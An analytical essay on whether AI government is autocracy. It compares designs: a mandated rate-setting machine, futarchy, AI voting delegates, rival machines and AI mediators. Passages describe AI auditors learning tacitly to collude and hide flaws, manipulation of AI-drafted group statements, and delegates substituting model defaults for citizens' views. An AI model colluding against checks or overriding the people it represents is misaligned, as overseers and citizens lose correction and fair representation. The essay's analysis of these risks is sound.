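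In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that any power some people have over others raises objections based on individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination. Good results may outweigh these objections but cannot fully answer them. Lazar thinks people can exercise this power properly if they have justified aims, legitimate procedures and the authority to use it, and he does not want to abolish government by algorithm. However, his three objections do not apply equally to a human autocrat and a machine.

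| Objection | Against a kind autocrat | Against a benevolent machine that nobody controls |
|---|---|---|
| Individual freedom | He could interfere with anyone at will | It could too, though it has no moods or favourites |
| Social equality | He stands above everyone else | No citizen stands above another, so the objection is weak unless a machine can be a social superior |
| Collective self-determination | He decides what the country becomes | It decides what the country becomes, so the objection is just as strong |

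### When good results are enough

Instrumentalists about legitimacy hold that a government has the right to rule if it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative. They value democracy only as long as it does this. Danaher is not sure that anyone holds this view in its pure form, but Stone and Mittelstadt attribute a results-based view to Raz and to the philosophers Richard Arneson and Christopher Wellman.

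Danaher objects that if only results mattered, a court could justifiably mistreat witnesses to reach more accurate verdicts. Instrumentalists can answer that the witnesses' suffering is itself a bad result, and so is the loss of a say in government. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that even a good despot would leave his people passive and stunt their minds. If that harm outweighed the machine's benefits, instrumentalists would reject the machine too.

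Arneson distinguishes running your own life from running other people's. The friend with the risky investments has a claim to control his own money, but a voter who helps decide what everyone pays in tax exercises power over millions of others. Arneson denies that anyone has a basic right to such power, and thinks its holders must justify it by how well it serves the people subject to it. On this view, voters who refused to give way to a better ruler would be like a mother who insisted on operating on her child herself rather than leaving it to a surgeon.

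Refusing machine rule could do great harm. Suppose a country has 30 million voters, and machine rule would prevent 10,000 early deaths a year. Each voter would give up one vote in 30 million, which almost never decides an election, while the people saved might gain decades of life. Anyone who prefers elections has to explain to the families of those who would die why keeping that vote matters more.

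Defenders of self-government do not have to claim that voting matters more than any number of lives. Stone and Mittelstadt note that even apartheid South Africa, though illegitimate, could justifiably enforce its law against murder. Doing so did not give the government a right to rule. Someone could likewise accept a machine's rule during a famine and still think it should hand power back afterwards. Arneson's argument is also stronger when voters are considered one at a time. But together they control a great deal, and a people may have an interest in governing itself even if no single voter decides an election.

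Even if the two sides agreed on all the facts and on how much each death matters, they would still disagree about whether people have a complaint against a power they cannot control if it never treats them badly. Instrumentalists say no, while Pettit, Lazar, and Stone and Mittelstadt say people do have a complaint, just as a slave has one against a master who dies without ever giving her an order.

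Her case makes their premise persuasive, but it also involves a man who owns her. Without him, some of the wrong disappears because no person stands above her, but she still has no say over the power that could decide how she lives. People who think having no say is enough to make her unfree should say the same of a benevolent machine's subjects, however well it has governed.

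## Are there forms of AI government that would not be autocracy?

A machine is not an algorithmic ruler if people keep final power over it, but there are many possible roles between ruling and filling in forms. The table shows how five designs would do on the five tests if they worked as intended.

| Design | Who sets the goals | What the government can know | How mistakes come to light | Who can correct them | Who can remove the machine |
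|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine with a narrow mandate | Parliament | Enough for one well-measured job | Outsiders compare results with a target | A minister with an override | Parliament, by not renewing the mandate |
| Votes on values, bets on beliefs | Voters | Whatever traders will bet on | Traders who were wrong lose money | Anyone who bets against the forecast | Voters |
| An AI delegate for each citizen | Citizens, as their delegates understand them | Citizens' views, with errors | Citizens check their delegates' votes | Each citizen | Each citizen, for her own delegate |
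| Rival machines | Whoever designs them | More than one system would | The machines examine one another | A machine that can block a decision | Nobody, unless humans keep that power |
| Machines that advise and mediate | Humans | What people tell the machine and what they know themselves | Courts, press and elections | Humans | Humans |

### A machine with a mandate that expires

Suppose a parliament lets an AI system set interest rates. The law requires it to keep inflation near 2% and gives it no other power. Each month the system publishes a forecast, a decision and its reasons. The finance minister can overrule it but must defend doing so in parliament. Its authority expires after five years unless parliament votes to renew it.

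No country has appointed such a machine, but central banks run by people show that an override can go unused. For decades, Australian law has let the treasurer overrule the Reserve Bank, but no treasurer has done so. In 2024 the Greens demanded that Treasurer Jim Chalmers use the power to force interest rates down, and he refused. The threat of an override may still restrain the bank.

With a machine, ministers might stop using the override for a good reason. If the machine is right on 95% of yes-or-no decisions, the minister's advisers are right on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 23 decisions in every 100. The machine will be right in 19 of those cases and the advisers in four. A minister who cannot tell which cases those four are should never overrule the machine, and after some years her officials may forget how to set rates without it. Rost adds that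 a machine far more capable than the lawmakers supervising it might understand them better than they understood it.

This design slides back into autocracy when nobody dares to use the override and parliament renews the mandate without debate. Officials could delay that by setting rates themselves for one month a year. They would probably make more mistakes that month, but would still know how to do the job if they had to take it back.

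### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a system he calls futarchy, in which people "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters decide what the country wants, and betting markets decide how to get it. A decision about a toll on city driving might go like this:

1. Parliament defines a measure of national welfare, such as an index from 0 to 100 that combines income, health and leisure.
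2. Somebody proposes the toll, and two markets open.
3. In the toll market, a contract pays £1 for each point on the index in ten years' time, but only if the toll becomes law. In the no-toll market, it pays the same amount only if the toll does not.
4. Contracts sell for £62 in the toll market and £59 in the no-toll market. Traders evidently expect the toll to raise welfare, so it becomes law.
5. Everybody who traded in the no-toll market gets their money back, and the toll market pays out ten years later.

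A haulier might expect the toll to disrupt deliveries so badly that the index reaches only 55. She can sell contracts at £62 and expect to make £7 on each. Her sales push the price down, so her knowledge affects the decision without her having to persuade an official. The expected profit gives her a reason to reveal what she knows, which a Soviet factory manager lacked. But if her sales lead to the toll being rejected, she only gets her money back, so she earns nothing when her knowledge has mattered most.

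Ordinary prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, have a good record. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites research finding that the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet on elections, beat the polls in the large majority of comparisons made more than 100 days before the vote. But an election settles such bets within months, while a toll's effect on national welfare may take years to appear and be hard to separate from other influences.

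Prices can also be misleading about a policy's effects. If ministers could still refuse a policy, and would approve a new airport only during a boom, traders would expect higher welfare with the airport than without it, even if the airport did harm. Rich people could try to push a price in the direction that suited them. Hanson answers that better-informed traders could easily profit by trading against them, but this is convincing only if enough of those traders are paying attention.

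No state has tried futarchy. Developers have built versions for DAOs, online organisations that manage shared funds through software and members' votes, according to *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025).

A single AI model could replace the betting by forecasting the index with and without each policy. Alternatively, software agents could trade with one another in a simulated market, which *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) calls an artificial prediction market. Either method could evaluate thousands of small policies that no human would bother to bet on.

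The haulier would then lose her means of correcting the forecast. She could still tell the machine what she knew, but nobody would pay her for being right, and *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) notes that people may choose to withhold information. A compromise would let machines trade alongside people in an open market. But if the machines won almost every bet, people would stop trading, and the price would reflect only the machines' forecasts.

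Futarchy would revert to autocracy through the definition of welfare. Parliament would have to choose hundreds of measures and weights, and replace each measure that stopped tracking what it was meant to. It would be easiest to ask the forecasting system for a draft. The system meant to serve voters' values would then write the index, and voters would approve it, perhaps without reading it. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* warns that even without an AI, a handful of people could determine the values built into a market that members approve in a routine vote.

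### An AI delegate for every citizen

César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, proposed in 2018 that people use digital twins, software agents that represent their political views. His *Augmented Democracy* presents them as a way for people to take part directly in many decisions. A citizen would choose an agent, which would learn her views from her answers to questions and, if she agreed, from her reading or messages. The agent would predict her vote on each bill. She could change the prediction or let it stand, and a computer would count the votes. She could support one party's tax policy and another's schools policy, which an election does not allow.

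The design depends on how well a model can represent a person. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studied 267 Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. He trained six language models on the choices of half the participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The predictions were right about 70 to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more accurate for liberals and graduates than for conservatives and people without degrees.

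Two people with the same details would have had the same delegate, so the experiment tested something closer to an opinion poll than a personal representative. The models were useful as a poll. The answers of a random 5% of participants explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with the whole group, and adding a model's predictions raised this to about 75%.

Predictions that are accurate overall can still have large errors for particular groups. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two models profiles of 5,141 Americans who had voted in 2020. Each model named the right candidate for about 85% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall result was off by only three points, but it underestimated men's support for the Democrats by almost 11 points and exaggerated the gap between men and women more than threefold.

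Asking Claude five times did not help, because it gave the same answer each time for over 99% of voters. Telling it not to under-represent racial and ethnic groups increased its worst racial error, which made Native American voters 26 points too Democratic instead of 12, although the sample included only 89 of them. Leaving gender out of the profiles did reduce the gender errors. Even the overall error of three points would be enough to reverse a vote that citizens would have decided by 51% to 49%.

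More personal data might produce better delegates, but the evidence conflicts. In one study, researchers interviewed over 1,000 people for two hours each and used the interviews to build a digital twin of each person. They reported 85% relative accuracy on a social survey, meaning the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency when asked again. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a twin that matched 68% would score 85%.

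*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found much less agreement between twins and the people they modelled. Researchers trained twins on people's answers to over 500 questions and compared them with the same people on 164 new outcomes in 19 studies. The average correlation was 0.20, so the twins' answers explained only about 4% of the differences between people. A twin can match most of a person's answers because most people agree. If 80% of a country supports free school meals, a twin that always votes yes will be right for 80% of citizens without using any information about them. A delegate also has to represent people where they differ, which newer models may do better.

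A delegate could also try to do what is best for its citizen instead of what she would do. Edmund Burke defended this kind of representation in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that their member of parliament owed them his judgement. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on 100 invented American voters. When GPT-4o predicted how they would vote on contested issues, 63% of the votes matched the model's default position, compared with 83% when it judged their long-term interests instead. The same change raised support for more immigration from 59% to 92%, averaged across the models tested.

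On questions where experts largely agree, such as cutting carbon emissions, the change moved votes towards the experts' view. But that view was also the models' default, so the experiment cannot show whether the models were reasoning about each voter's interests or just replacing her opinion with that default.

Hidalgo's design would become an autocracy again if its delegates all judged what was good for people and all ran on one company's model. Ten million such delegates would be close to a single voter with ten million votes. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that one capable agent could also collect the votes of many people who delegate to it. People already delegate too readily. In two experiments the paper cites, participants gave their votes away two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the groups did worse than if everyone had voted.

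Citizens could dismiss a bad delegate only if they noticed what it was doing. Gudiño-Rosero expects people who trust their delegates to lose interest in what they are voting for, and he worries that a government could use the personal data to watch or manipulate them. He suggests modeling elected politicians instead, based on their public records, and using the models to support decisions rather than make them. Even perfect delegates would not remove the cycles and trade-offs behind Arrow's theorem.

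No state lets AI delegates vote, and the nearest trials are in shareholder voting. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* reports that JPMorgan is building a system to vote on behalf of clients with $7 trillion in assets. Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who wrote it, ran his own test and found that AI could reproduce professional advisers' recommendations quite well, but that small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed the AI's recommendation. His lab also found that agents given repetitive, grinding work more often adopted the persona of an aggrieved Marxist, which would be a problem in a delegate representing a conservative.

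### Rival machines

A state could divide power among several AI systems from different developers. One might draft the budget, another check it for errors and waste, and a third confirm that it was lawful. The budget would take effect only if all three approved. James Madison defended a similar division among humans in 1788, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition".

The machines would check one another only if each did better by exposing the others' faults than by ignoring them. Suppose the auditing machine scores 10 points for exposing a flaw in the budget, and the budget machine responds by blocking the auditor's requests, so that the auditor loses 3 points a month. After four months the auditor has lost more than it gained. If the two are likely to work together for years, the auditor does better by not reporting the flaw, even if neither machine proposes a deal.

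In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues found similar behavior in simulated markets where simple pricing programs competed with each other. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other retaliated by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Governing differs from setting prices, but the experiment shows that programs can learn to collude without an agreement if they interact repeatedly and can retaliate.

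Designers could make retaliation harder by choosing a different auditor at random for each budget, so that the same two machines were rarely paired again. They could also reward auditors only for errors that human investigators confirmed, because rewarding every accusation would encourage false ones. Neither measure would catch mistakes that all the systems shared.

Rival machines might also achieve nothing. Hall gave a set of AI agents different goals and told them to govern themselves. In his words, they "drowned in process". Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they decided almost nothing of substance. His experiment is one of the few trials of this design.

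Dispersing power in this way, as Barak recommends, could make mistakes easier to find, but it does not by itself give citizens any power. Rivalry among the members of a military junta, for example, does not give their subjects a vote. The design avoids autocracy only while people choose the machines' goals and can replace any machine. It would become autocratic again if the machines began to approve one another's decisions routinely, or if one official gained the sole right to break deadlocks. A president with that right could wait for the machines to disagree and then decide everything himself.

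### Machines that advise and mediate

The last design leaves every decision to humans and uses AI to inform them or help them agree. It has gone furthest in practice, since governments and voters already consult AI systems. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and described in *Science* in 2024. It took small groups, typically of five people, through these steps:

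1. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model wrote several candidate statements of what the group might agree on.
3. Another model predicted how each member would rank the candidates, and a simulated election picked the winner.
4. The members criticised the winning statement in writing.
5. The machine used their criticisms to write revised statements, and the members chose the one they liked best.

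The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups also rose afterwards, by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population produced similar results.

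A 56% preference for the machine over human mediators is a modest lead, but a machine can serve thousands of groups at once. The machine did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024), a review co-written by several of the machine's creators, describes a more limited kind of mediation. In a study of American voters arguing about gun control, an AI suggested politer versions of their messages. The voters accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and reported better conversations and more respect for their opponents' right to disagree.

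Gudiño-Rosero later used data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment to test whether participants could manipulate an AI that writes group statements. Without protection, manipulated contributions changed the position of a small open model's statement in 58% of cases. His best defence reduced this to 20%, but it also changed about 15% of statements when nobody was attacking.

Other researchers have built a platform called Habermolt, where AI representatives deliberate for their users instead of helping them deliberate. Its creators warn in *Habermolt* (2026) that representatives that misstate people's views could distort the outcome while making participation look broad. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should help citizens express and understand views but should not speak for them.

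Hall's proposal is broader than any of these experiments. He uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see what is happening, understand trade-offs and contest power. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 451*, stresses that achieving this is much harder than building better AI. Hall divides the work into three layers.

The information layer would make voters and governments better informed. He cites research on American newspapers, which found that where coverage was more intensive, voters knew more about their candidates and legislators worked harder. Current models are not ready for this. In Japan, they recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they had access to a lot of material from the party's website and very little from established newspapers.

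In the representation layer, each citizen would have an AI agent that followed council meetings, claimed benefits and filed comments on proposed rules. It might also suggest how to vote. A company would still own the model behind the agent, and Hall asks whether such an agent would lodge a complaint against the company that made it.

The governance layer is meant to answer that question, and Hall calls it the hardest and most speculative. AI companies' published constitutions do not bind them, because the company that writes one also interprets it and can rewrite it at any time. He suggests a convention of companies, governments, researchers and civil society to negotiate binding rules. A company could promise to let outsiders halt its work once its competitors had made the same promise, much as states do in arms control. He admits that governments, customers and the public do not currently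 put enough pressure on companies to make this happen. Hall's consulting income from Meta and a16z crypto, an investment firm, is relevant to his argument for building institutions faster rather than slowing AI down.

Under Abiri's proposal for public constitutional AI, citizens would draft a constitution and developers would have to train their models on it. This would supply some of the binding rules that Hall finds missing, and it would cover private companies' models as well as the government's. Abiri also proposes AI courts and a compliance system.

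Abiri thinks that having the public draft a model's constitution would help with two defects in AI's authority. One is opacity, and the other is what he calls the political community deficit: a model works from statistical patterns and does not share in the life and arguments of the people it affects. Public drafting would tie the model to one community's debates. Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment because it assumes that training a model on a constitution makes the model follow it. Companies have tried public input on a small scale, but no country has adopted his scheme.

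This design passes all five tests more easily than the others, because ministers, judges and voters keep their present powers. It also offers the smallest gain, since they can ignore good advice. It would slide back into autocracy through the way the system frames decisions. A minister who asks for options on housing may receive three and choose among them without learning that the system dropped a fourth. If her opponents, the newspapers and the voters all consult the same system, nobody else will mention the fourth option either. Abiri's constitution could have the same problem, because citizens who met to amend it would probably ask an AI shaped by the existing constitution to summarise their views and draft the text.

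Using several independent systems would make a missing option easier to notice, as would publishing everything people had submitted alongside the machine's summary. Some officials and citizens would still occasionally have to write their own housing bill to see what the machines had left out.
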